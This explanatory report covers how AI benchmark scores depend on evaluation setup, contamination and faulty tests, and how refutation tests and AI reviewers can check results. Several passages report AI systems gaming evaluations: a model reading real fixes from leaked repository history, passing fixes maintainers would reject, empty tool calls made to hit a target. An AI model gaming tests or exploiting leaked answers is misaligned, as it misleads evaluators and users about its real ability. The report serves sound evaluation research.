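In a newsletter post, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, used GPQA Diamond to show how an evaluator measures a model's score. The evaluator writes a prompt around each question, sets the temperature and sends the prompt to the model, often through another company's servers. A program then extracts the chosen letter from the model's response and compares it with the answer key, and the evaluator averages the results. Four popular evaluation harnesses each use a different prompt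 for this benchmark, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

An agent also needs a scaffold, tools, and limits on time and memory. Many examples below come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, then edits the code. It succeeds if the edited code passes tests that the model has not seen.

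Three sources report measured effects of these choices. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large set of agent tests at AWS, Amazon's cloud company. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a project to collect evaluation results in one format.

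| Choice | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, several combinations | 74% to 80%, a range that chance could explain | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning effort | gpt-oss-20b on the mathematics test AIME 2025, low or high effort | 37.1% or 91.7% | OpenAI's model card |
| Tools | gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 at medium effort, without or with tools | 72.1% or 90.4% | OpenAI's model card |
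| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15% difference | Epoch AI |
| Interface to the model | MiniMax's own interface or a common standard one, on the agent test tau-bench | 23 points apart, according to MiniMax | Epoch AI |
| Time and memory limits | Command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, with or without limits | Roughly 5 to 10 points higher without | Gupta and colleagues |
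| Harness, including grading | LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 63.7% or 48.8% | Batzner and colleagues |
| Averaging | Llama 2 7B on the WikiText collection, per token or per word | Perplexity of 5.47 or 8.79 | Batzner and colleagues |

Perplexity, in the last row, measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is e raised to the power of the average prediction error, which is the total error divided by the length of the text. Both programs computed the same total error, but one measured length in tokens and the other in words. A reader who compared the two perplexities would think one model was much better than the other.

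The effects depend on the benchmark. Tools added 18 points to gpt-oss-20b's score on AIME 2025 at medium effort but only about one point on GPQA Diamond, where calculation helps less.

Epoch AI also tested open-weight models through many providers and found that some cut answers off early or returned nothing. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, did not pass the reasoning setting on to Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels of effort. An evaluator who asked for high effort could have published a low score without noticing the fault.

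Evaluators also differ in what they do with problems that don't run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 16 problems, out of 500, that it leaves out because they don't work reliably on its computers. Leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Counting all 16 as failures would lower it to about 58%.

### One attempt, several attempts or a vote

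Suppose a model answers each of four multiple-choice questions five times.

| Right answer | The model's five answers | Attempts right | At least one right? | Most common answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B, B, B, B, B | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| C | C, C, C, A, D | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| A | A, D, D, D, B | 1 | Yes | No |
| D | B, B, B, C, B | 0 | No | No |

The model got 9 of 20 attempts right, so its single-attempt score is 45%. Its best-of-five score is 75%, because it found the right answer to three of the four questions at least once. Its majority-vote score is 50%.

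A best-of-five score measures how well users could do if they could recognise the right answer. Programmers with good tests may be able to, but people asking science questions usually can't. Majority voting needs no answer key, and it helps when the model's most frequent answer is the right one. On the third question it made the result worse by discarding the only correct attempt. A company that compares its own majority-vote score with a rival's single-attempt score gives itself an advantage.

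### Where outside scores matched the developers' own

Epoch AI looked for this kind of inflation on GPQA Diamond. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score with the score Epoch AI measured. The published scores ranged from 2.8 points higher (Llama 4 Maverick, 69.8% against 67.0%) to 2.7 points lower (Mistral Large, 48.6% against 51.3%). None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI found no sign that developers had used majority voting to raise their scores.

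This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the test could easily have missed small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be about four to six points too high to stand out. Those errors also seem to include chance variation from the choice of benchmark questions, which was the same for both scores. Mistral's figure came from a third party it had endorsed. Of the seven scores developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's. If errors in either direction were equally likely, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time.

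An agent's score is harder to measure again because it depends so much on the scaffold. Gupta and colleagues built a simple scaffold and ran 38 models on up to four benchmarks, usually five times each. Of the 66 published scores they could compare with their own, 44 fell within their 95% confidence interval, 17 were below it and five were above it. Outsiders could therefore reach most of the developers' scores, and some of those scores were lower than the model could achieve.

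Gupta and colleagues adapted the scaffold to each family of models. Telling Claude models to aim for a certain number of tool calls, such as 50 or more, made them check their work against the real code instead of relying on assumptions. The same instruction often made Gemini and Grok models produce empty calls until they reached the number. Using identical prompts for every model is therefore not necessarily fair. But an evaluator who adjusts the scaffold for each model may tune it to the benchmark. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring a model's best performance.

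Epoch AI's own results show how much an evaluator's setup can lower models' scores. In February 2026 it overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and reran key models, and their scores rose significantly. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 68% with Epoch AI's scaffold, compared with the 76.3% that OpenAI had reported, and GPT-5.2 scored 74%. The post doesn't make clear whether the 68% came before or after the overhaul, so these figures don't show how much of the gap the new setup closed.

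Comparing answers to individual questions can reveal the cause of a difference. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's public collection of evaluations, and compared the new scores with the official ones question by question. The two sets agreed well overall, according to IBM Research's article about the project, *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. On the WikiFact test, about 92% of scores agreed, and randomness in the models' answers could explain the rest.

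Two other benchmarks had faults that an average would have hidden. On a reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia model contained empty answers that had all scored zero. The new run produced real answers, a few of which were right, so the official score was the faulty one. On a test of matching product listings, the order of the data rows had changed between software versions, so the same instructions selected entirely different questions and the two scores could not be compared.

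### Rebuilding an undocumented setup

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it reported 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort. It did not publish the scaffold or fully describe the tools, so outsiders could download the model but could not repeat the test.

Some outside scores for the gpt-oss models were far lower than OpenAI's. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured 69% on MMLU for the 20b model and 64% for the 120b model. OpenAI had reported 80.4% and 85.9%, respectively, even at low effort. Nobody has established the cause, but the smaller model scoring higher than the larger one is a reason to check the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b scored 26% on the official leaderboard, compared with the 62.4% OpenAI reported.

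Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, found a clue in the logs behind that 26%. The model had called a tool named "apply_patch" 860 times, although the scaffold had no such tool. Mavrin suspected that it had learned to use the tool during training, and set out to discover what else it expected:

1. He gave the smaller model 651 pieces of reasoning from earlier agent runs, with no tools defined, and recorded which tools it tried to call.
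2. He asked it to list its tools. It named more than 170, most of them invented.
3. He kept the ones that it both named and actually called. These included tools for listing files, searching them and opening them.
4. He defined these tools for the model and checked that it used them. In one set of prompts, its use of the file-listing tool rose from 29% to 99%.

The model used the tools reliably when he defined them in the system message (the opening instructions), but not when he defined them where OpenAI's documentation recommends.

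The model had also learned a message format called Harmony. Most software translates it into a more common format, which can distort the messages, so Mavrin wrote a scaffold that used Harmony directly. With both changes, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at high effort and 53.3% at medium effort, compared with the 60.7% and 53.2% that OpenAI reported. On AIME 2025 with tools, it scored 91.7%, compared with OpenAI's 90.4%.

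The close agreement shows that OpenAI's scores were attainable, but not that OpenAI used the same setup. Mavrin knew the numbers he was trying to reach. In the high-effort runs, he also restarted any that exceeded the model's memory limit until they finished, which gave the model extra chances. He plausibly attributes the 36-point gap for gpt-oss-120b to the scaffold as well, but he didn't rerun that model. OpenAI could have prevented most of this uncertainty by publishing the tool definitions and scaffold.

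### Scores that repeat but mislead

Repeating a benchmark also repeats the effects of contamination. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem after seeing only its ID.

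These recitations prove that the models had seen some of the problems in training. They don't show how many points this added to each score, because a model that remembers a problem might have been able to solve it anyway. But OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen.

Like Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark contained faulty questions. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests accepted only one way of writing a correct fix. One required a function called "get_annotation", which does not appear in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

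If those 82 problems were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, no model could score above about 84% without it. But Vals AI, which also tests models independently, has since measured success rates for Claude Opus 5 that work out to about 97% overall. Either many of the faulty problems are solvable, perhaps by guessing what the tests check for, or the model remembers the fixes, and running the benchmark again cannot show which explanation is right.

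Bad work can also pass the tests. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written fixes that had passed. They would have rejected many of the fixes. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the result may not hold for the rest.

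Sometimes a model can look up the answers during the test. The developer IQuestLab first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its model IQuest-Coder. According to AiCybr's blog review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the company had used outdated test environments in which the project's history included later changes to the code, so the model could look up the real fix. IQuestLab had published its logs, and a Hacker News commenter credits participants in an online thread with working out what had happened. The company retested the model in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

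Switching to a newer benchmark doesn't necessarily solve this problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but Gupta and colleagues found that its public test environments also exposed later changes, which raised some models' scores by up to 6.9%. Four of the five published scores they could not match were on this benchmark, and the leak may explain some of those if the developers' models used it. Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, released a validated public version with 642 tasks in September 2026, according to the software vendor Morph. The earlier public set had 731.

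### Publishing the best of many variants

The best-documented case of developers publishing only their best result involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes. A user writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then uses the votes to give each model a score. The difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of d points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of votes, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

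In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies could test many private variants of a model on the leaderboard and publish only one. They counted 27 such variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

Even if all 27 models were identical, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true score. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked in between. The 95% intervals on the two scores extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical models would therefore score about 20 points too high on average.

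The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the two scores agree within their margins of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company exploits those margins when it publishes only its luckiest result. Arena's argument about the size of the effect is better. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that the gain disappears as new users vote on the released model. New votes do correct for luck, since they don't depend on the earlier ones.

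A simulation by Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that defends the leaderboard, objects that the result depends entirely on how widely Singh and colleagues assumed the variants' scores would vary. A large gain does require variants that really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model did differ in a second experiment, scoring 1,097 and 1,059, although Cohere had considered both good enough to release.

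Arena considers it a benefit that companies can find their best model this way. New votes won't remove this advantage, because the chosen variant really is better at winning votes. But it may be no better at anything else, and developers who tested only one variant had no such choice. The programmer Willison complained that Arena's first replies had avoided this point.

Arena also says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories during the months they studied, and think many developers did not know about the option. They recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting how many a developer can test at once. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena instead planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes.

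### New questions and hidden questions

If a model may have seen the old questions, an evaluator can write new ones of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did an early version of this for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had long used to compare image classifiers. They built a new test set by following the original procedure, and accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. The models that had done best on the old photographs still tended to do best on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and that years of tuning to the old test set had not caused the drop.

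A current example is SWE-rebench, which regularly collects new programming problems. According to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*, the February 2026 edition used problems that people reported between 2 January and 1 March. Models that finished training before then could not have learned the answers. The top six models were only 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, at around 80%, but nearly six points apart on the new problems. The article treats the wider gap as a sign of how some of the models got their earlier scores.

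The evidence for that is weak. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, the new edition had only 57 problems, so six points is a difference of about three problems. With so few problems, the edition's highest score, 65.3%, has a standard error of about six points, so the larger gap could easily be due to chance. The fact that every model scored well below 80% is more informative, but the new problems may have been harder.

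New questions also lose their value once developers can train on them, so somebody has to keep writing more. Hidden questions last longer, but to test a closed model, the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models receive every prompt the leaderboard sends to those models. Outsiders also can't check hidden questions for mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers could find 82 faulty problems only because they had the problems and the tests.

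### Telling a harder test from an inflated score

A lower score on new questions could mean that the old score was inflated or that the new questions are harder. The evaluator needs to compare the model with a group that cannot have memorised the old answers, such as people with the relevant skills or models trained before the old questions were published. Suppose experts score 80% on the old questions and 72% on the new ones, while a model drops from 80% to 60%. Difficulty can explain about eight points of the model's drop. Contamination could explain the other 12, but the new questions may also contain something that is hard only for models.

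A similar drop in every model's score may suggest that the new test is harder, but doesn't prove it, because all the models may have trained on the old questions. The three that OpenAI examined had done so to some extent. If every model had, comparing only recent models with one another would hide the problem.

The dates of the questions can provide stronger evidence of contamination. If a benchmark collects questions from the same source every month, an evaluator can plot each model's score by month. Contamination would make each model's score fall at about the time its own training data ended, while a change in difficulty would affect all the models in the same month.

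The evaluator also has to check that the new questions match the old ones. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues used human labellers' judgements to choose photographs of similar difficulty to the originals. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) showed that random errors in those judgements had made the new set harder than intended. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Even a carefully matched test can therefore produce a gap that looks like a fault in the models.

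### What a report must contain

A checkable claim already names the model version, the questions, the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts. For another party to repeat the measurement, the report should also give:

- the company that served the model or, for downloaded weights, the software that ran them
- the scaffold's version, the definition of every tool and the message format
- the benchmark's version, and which questions the evaluator left out and why
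- the time and memory limits, and whether the model had access to the internet or to later versions of the code
- how several attempts became one score, and how the evaluator counted failed requests
- the grading program, or the grading model and its prompt
- the number of models, prompts and settings that the team tried before choosing this one
- the model's answer and grade for each question, and the uncertainty of the final score

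Epoch AI's page for SWE-bench Verified covers much of this. It describes the prompt, tools, questions, token limits and test environment, and lists each change to the setup with its expected effect on scores. Few reports are as complete. Of the results Batzner and colleagues collected, 98% did not identify the platform that served the model. On average across the collection's 31 reporting formats, only 23% of entries gave the temperature. Most of these details would take almost no effort to publish, since the evaluator had to choose them before running the test.

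## Trying to refute a result before it is released

Repeating a benchmark also repeats its faults. Finding those faults requires a refutation test, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. Authors can run most of these tests before they publish, when mistakes are still easy to correct.

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the ways in which the claim could be false.
2. For each one, choose a test that would probably expose it.
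3. Before running the test, write down which outcome would count as a failure.
4. Give the work to somebody who gains from finding a fault.
5. Publish all the attempts, including those that the claim survived.

The table applies the first three steps to the imaginary claim that a new prompt beats the best old one by 3 points on GPQA Diamond.

| How the claim could be false | Test | Failing outcome |
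|---|---|---|
| The gain was luck | Compare both prompts on 1,000 new questions of the same kind | The gain is below 1 point |
| The old prompt was badly tuned | Let a supporter of the old prompt tune it, with equal effort | The gain is below 1 point |
| The new prompt only makes the model reason for longer | Give both prompts the same amount of reasoning | The gain is below 1 point |
| The new prompt contains hints from the test | Compare its examples with the test questions | Any example matches a question |

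Writing down in advance which result would count as a failure limits critics as well as authors. If a critic runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of failing a true claim, the chance that at least one fails it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Some claims can't be refuted because no result would count as a failure. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private. Carlini objected that its creators called it private without defining privacy, so nobody could show that it had failed.

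The fourth step matters because authors usually want their claim to survive, so a supporter of the old prompt will look harder than they will for ways to improve it. The fifth step lets readers judge how rigorous the tests were, since "survived testing" could mean one weak test or ten strong ones.

### Shuffling the labels

In a shuffled-label test, the checker randomly reassigns the right answers among the examples and repeats the whole analysis. Shuffling leaves nothing to learn, so a sound method should do no better than guessing.

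Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether patients will recover. The test set has ten patients, each with an even chance of recovery, and the researcher has 1,024 yes-or-no measurements of each patient, none related to recovery. By luck, about 11 of the measurements will match at least nine of the ten outcomes. If the researcher chooses measurements by looking at all the patients, including those in the test set, the model may score 90% or more. Shuffling the outcomes and repeating the whole procedure, including the selection, will give about the same score, which shows that the score came from the selection.

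The test misses other faults. If the data include a drug that doctors prescribe only after recovery, shuffling the outcomes also breaks the link between the drug and recovery, so the score drops to chance, as it would for a sound model.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, adapted the idea to an AI analyst. They gave 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, to the agent GPT-5.2-Codex and asked it to answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with its values intact and 100 times with the values in every column shuffled. In each run, the researchers also changed something that should not matter, such as the column names.

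They considered a "yes" well supported if the average answer for the real data was reliably above 50 and the answers for the real and shuffled data overlapped by less than 20%. Five datasets met both conditions and six did not. For five of those six, the agent's average answer was below 50, so there was no "yes" to support. The sixth was a dataset about schools, where the agent leaned towards yes (55.8 on average) but its answers overlapped by 28% with those for shuffled data. Its answers for this dataset also varied so much that a single run could easily have produced either a yes or a no. The agent's stated confidence was a poor indicator of how stable its conclusions were.

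### Removing the supposed cause

If a method's gain comes from the component its authors credit, removing that component should remove the gain. Researchers call this test an ablation. Everything else has to stay the same, which AI agents often neglect. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, points out that an agent that changes the method, the dataset and a hyperparameter together has not tested its hypothesis, because any of the three could explain the difference in results.

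Several prominent results have changed when somebody altered the supposed cause. Schaeffer and colleagues describe papers, including one in *Nature*, which warned that AI models would rapidly get worse as they trained on the output of earlier models. In those experiments, each new model trained only on the output of the model before it. When other researchers used a more realistic mixture of real and generated data, the models got little or no worse, which showed that most of the damage had come from throwing away the real data. Schaeffer was one of those researchers, so the account partly covers his own work.

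An ablation can mislead if the parts of a method interact. Two components may each make the other unnecessary, so removing either one changes nothing, even though removing both would severely hurt performance. A checker should therefore also try removing both at once.

### Tuning the rival method properly

Published papers sometimes compare a new method with a badly tuned rival, or baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Its creators reported an improvement over a widely used optimizer, but another researcher found that they had tuned the older one badly. He never wrote this up as a paper because he thought the field would not value it, so readers could learn of it only on Twitter.

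The baseline also has to be strong. An award-winning ICML 2022 paper reported that a method of condensing training data protected people's privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that a standard older method did better.

### Searching for data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model or method during development. Benchmark contamination is one form, but leakage can also occur in a small study with no language model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight kinds in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. The last column of the table lists a possible way to look for each.

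| Kind of leakage | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data | Test it on new data |
| Preparing training and test data together | Averages from both sets fill in missing values | Repeat the step with the training data alone |
| Selecting measurements on all the data | The 1,024 irrelevant measurements above | Shuffle the labels |
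| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets | Search for matching records |
| Illegitimate information | The model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs | Ask a specialist what would be known at the time, and remove the rest |
| Information from the future | The training data are more recent than the test data | Split the data by date |
| Related examples in both sets | Images of one patient are in both | Split the data by patient |
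| Unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism | Test the full range of cases |

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, from 17 fields, in which researchers had documented such errors in their own fields. Together, these papers identified 294 affected studies. Their Princeton University project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, later listed 648 affected studies in 30 fields, in a table dated May 2024.

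The later count includes more reviews, so the increase doesn't show that leakage became more common. One review of legal research contributed 156 of the 648. Twenty of the reviews also give the number of studies they examined. Together, those twenty found 560 affected studies out of 1,014, or 55%. Without the legal review, the share is 48%. Neither figure is an estimate for science as a whole, since people are more likely to review a field when they suspect a problem. However, most reviewers read the papers but not the code, so they probably missed some errors.

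Kapoor and Narayanan examined civil war prediction in detail. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

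Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that authors answer 21 questions about leakage, giving a specific argument for why each kind is absent. Authors can still answer wrongly, and checking their answers requires the data and code that runs. But explaining why each measurement would be available when the prediction is made may help authors notice one that wouldn't.

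### A bound that no correct result can exceed

A checker can sometimes refute a number with arithmetic alone. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, did this for a number in a paper that a leading security conference had accepted. The paper described a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer.

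The defence protected a classifier of handwritten digits. Each pixel in the images has a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The authors reported more than 60% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.5. Carlini showed that this was impossible:

1. An attacker with this much freedom can set every pixel to 0.5. A black pixel rises by 0.5, a white one falls by 0.5, and every other pixel changes by less.
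2. Any image of any digit can therefore become the same plain grey square.
3. The classifier now receives the same picture every time, so it cannot tell the digits apart.
4. If the ten digits are equally common, it will be right 10% of the time at best.

The argument doesn't depend on how the defence works. A score above 60% means that the authors' simulated attack was much weaker than it should have been. They also reported 83% accuracy without an attack but 94% under attack, which was suspicious for the same reason, since an attacker could have done more harm by leaving the images alone. The authors replied that their defence removed noise from the images, but this doesn't explain why their attack did less damage than no attack.

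The bound shows that there is an error but doesn't identify it. Carlini found a bug in the evaluation code, and changing one line reduced the accuracy to 0%. The authors then added a component that the paper had not described. Carlini defeated this second version with another one-line change, and a third version in the same way. Each repair made the defence different from the one in the paper.

A bound is only as reliable as its assumptions. The grey-square argument needs almost none, but the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified was weaker because some of the faulty problems may have been solvable. A score below a bound may still be wrong. The same faulty attack could have produced a score of 9%, which the bound would not have ruled out.

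Carlini, who has broken more than 30 published defences, wondered why so few people check the papers that propose them. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next defence before he does.

### What it means to survive a test

Passing a test is stronger evidence for a claim when the test catches more of the false claims. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 claims are true, and that a test catches 60% of the false ones and never rejects a true one. It will catch 180 of the 300 false claims and miss 120, so about 15% of the 820 claims that pass will be false.

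| Tests passed | True claims left | False claims left | Chance that a surviving claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| One test | 700 | 120 | 15% |
| Two independent tests | 700 | 48 | 6% |
| Two tests, where the second catches 20% of what the first missed | 700 | 96 | 12% |
| Two tests with the same blind spots | 700 | 120 | 15% |

In general, if a claim has a probability p of being true and passes n independent tests that each catch a share c of false claims, the chance that it is false is

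(1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ]

Two tests are independent if a false claim that passes one is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the other. Running the same leakage search twice does not meet this condition. A leakage search and a comparison with a properly tuned baseline come much closer, because they detect different faults.

Weak tests achieve little. A test that catches only 5% of false claims would lower the chance from 30% to 29%.

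The share of errors that a test catches is usually unknown. Checkers can estimate it by planting errors in sound work and counting how many the test finds. Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, so the estimate is probably too high.

### AI reviewers that share blind spots

AI agents have made refutation tests much easier to run. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that researchers who use agents to analyse existing data should therefore publish their best attempts to refute the result along with it. It also proposes that journals have reviewers use agents to try to refute a paper's main claim.

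To show the danger, the researchers gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no such relationship. Both succeeded using methods the researchers considered defensible. The first found that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported no evidence of a relationship.

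The results conflict less than the agents' conclusions do. The second agent gave its estimate per 1 nmol/L. Converted to per 10 nmol/L, its interval runs from a drop of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first found. But a reader who saw only one of the conclusions would still misjudge how settled the question was.

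More analysis of the same survey cannot show whether vitamin D causes the difference. Healthier people may have more vitamin D because they spend more time outdoors, for instance. Fa and Culjak conclude that an agent's finding from existing data should remain a hypothesis until somebody tests it with a new experiment. Machine learning researchers can often run that experiment by training another model.

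Fa and Culjak suggest that the agent that produced an analysis should also criticise it. That is better than no criticism, but an agent may overlook the same mistake twice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far even different companies' models share mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between two models' errors, then k models are worth

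k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, about the same as its best member's 71.8%.

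Some of the shared "errors" may not be errors. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, and nine models that reject a narrow majority's answer may be right. But ambiguous sentences probably don't explain the whole effect, because the number of effective votes was almost the same, at 2.0, on a different task where the panel was right 93% of the time. A unanimous verdict from AI reviewers is therefore much weaker evidence than one from the same number of independent reviewers. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes identifying the approvals most at risk from shared errors and checking those against outside evidence.

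In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used AI agents to find flaws in software and other agents to reject false reports. Some of the reviewing agents saw only the claim, so that the argument for it could not influence them. In the final version of the process, every surviving report also had to pass a practical test, and a model from a different family reviewed it.

An early failure prompted the practical test. Ten reviewers had all confirmed a reported flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would have helped attackers read encrypted messages. A fresh agent then compiled the software and ran three test cases. The software's responses did not reveal the information an attacker would need, so the flaw did not exist. The reviewers had all made the same wrong assumption about what the program did with an altered message.

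Unanimous rejections can be wrong too. In a different program, the reviewers all dismissed a flaw because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file, which an attacker would struggle to deliver. Agarwal had another agent check, and it found a way to trigger the flaw with a 4.8 KB file. The flaw is now listed in the public register of security vulnerabilities.

The process rejected about 135 of 171 reports, or 79%. Agarwal did not check how many of the rejected reports were true, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. The model from another family made only about 3% of the rejections, but it came last, after earlier stages had removed most of the bad reports. In one project, it found errors in three of 19 repairs that reviewers from the first family had approved. Agarwal worked alone, changed the process along the way and never tested it with one stage removed at a time, so the study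 can't show how much each part contributed.

The best evidence for using a different model family comes from single cases like these. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes another. The researchers had preregistered their study and obtained a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁵, but reviews by models from another family kept them from publishing an unsound result. A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a faulty measurement. A later review of the draft found an alternative explanation for a second result, which the researchers and same-family reviewers had missed, and they ran a new experiment to address it.

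In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 design payments to discourage university instructors from inflating grades, and had OpenAI's Codex try to refute each claim. Codex disproved three that Koren had initially believed, including the claim that the payments could always add up to zero, so that the university would need no subsidy. Reviewers that try hard to find faults also raise false alarms.

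The disproof is short enough for a person to check. Each instructor's payment contains an adjustment that depends only on the other instructors' grades. Differentiating the total payment once with respect to every instructor's grade therefore makes all the adjustments vanish. If the payments always added up to zero, the rest of the expression would vanish too, but it does not.

Codex also raised many wrong objections. It treated standard conventions as errors and required more generality than the claims needed. Koren's rule is that every objection is "a lead, not a verdict", and that a person must check the algebra before accepting or dismissing it. Objections that identified real errors usually included a counterexample or pointed to a specific step that didn't follow. Agents in the ICML challenge made the same kind of mistake when they wrongly claimed to have falsified results. Koren did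 not count the wrong objections, and the account covers only one problem and one pair of models, so it shows that such a reviewer can catch real errors but not how reliably.

Conferences have begun to measure what AI adds to ordinary peer review. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended help from a language model, or with structured help. Senior reviewers then judged the reviews without knowing how each had been produced. This comparison should show whether AI makes reviews look better to experts, but testing whether it helps reviewers catch false claims would require papers with known errors.

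### A conference track for refutations

Few researchers build a career on refuting other people's results. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that machine learning conferences create a separate track for such work, with peer review and a link from each refutation to the original paper. They argue that the largest conferences currently have no good way to attach a correction to a published paper or to withdraw one without its authors' consent. For example, the Doc2Vec paper, which presents a method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has publicly stated that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

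The reproducibility track that NeurIPS opened in 2026 meets part of this need. The proposal would also cover papers whose numbers are right but whose conclusions are wrong, such as those that warn about models training on generated data.

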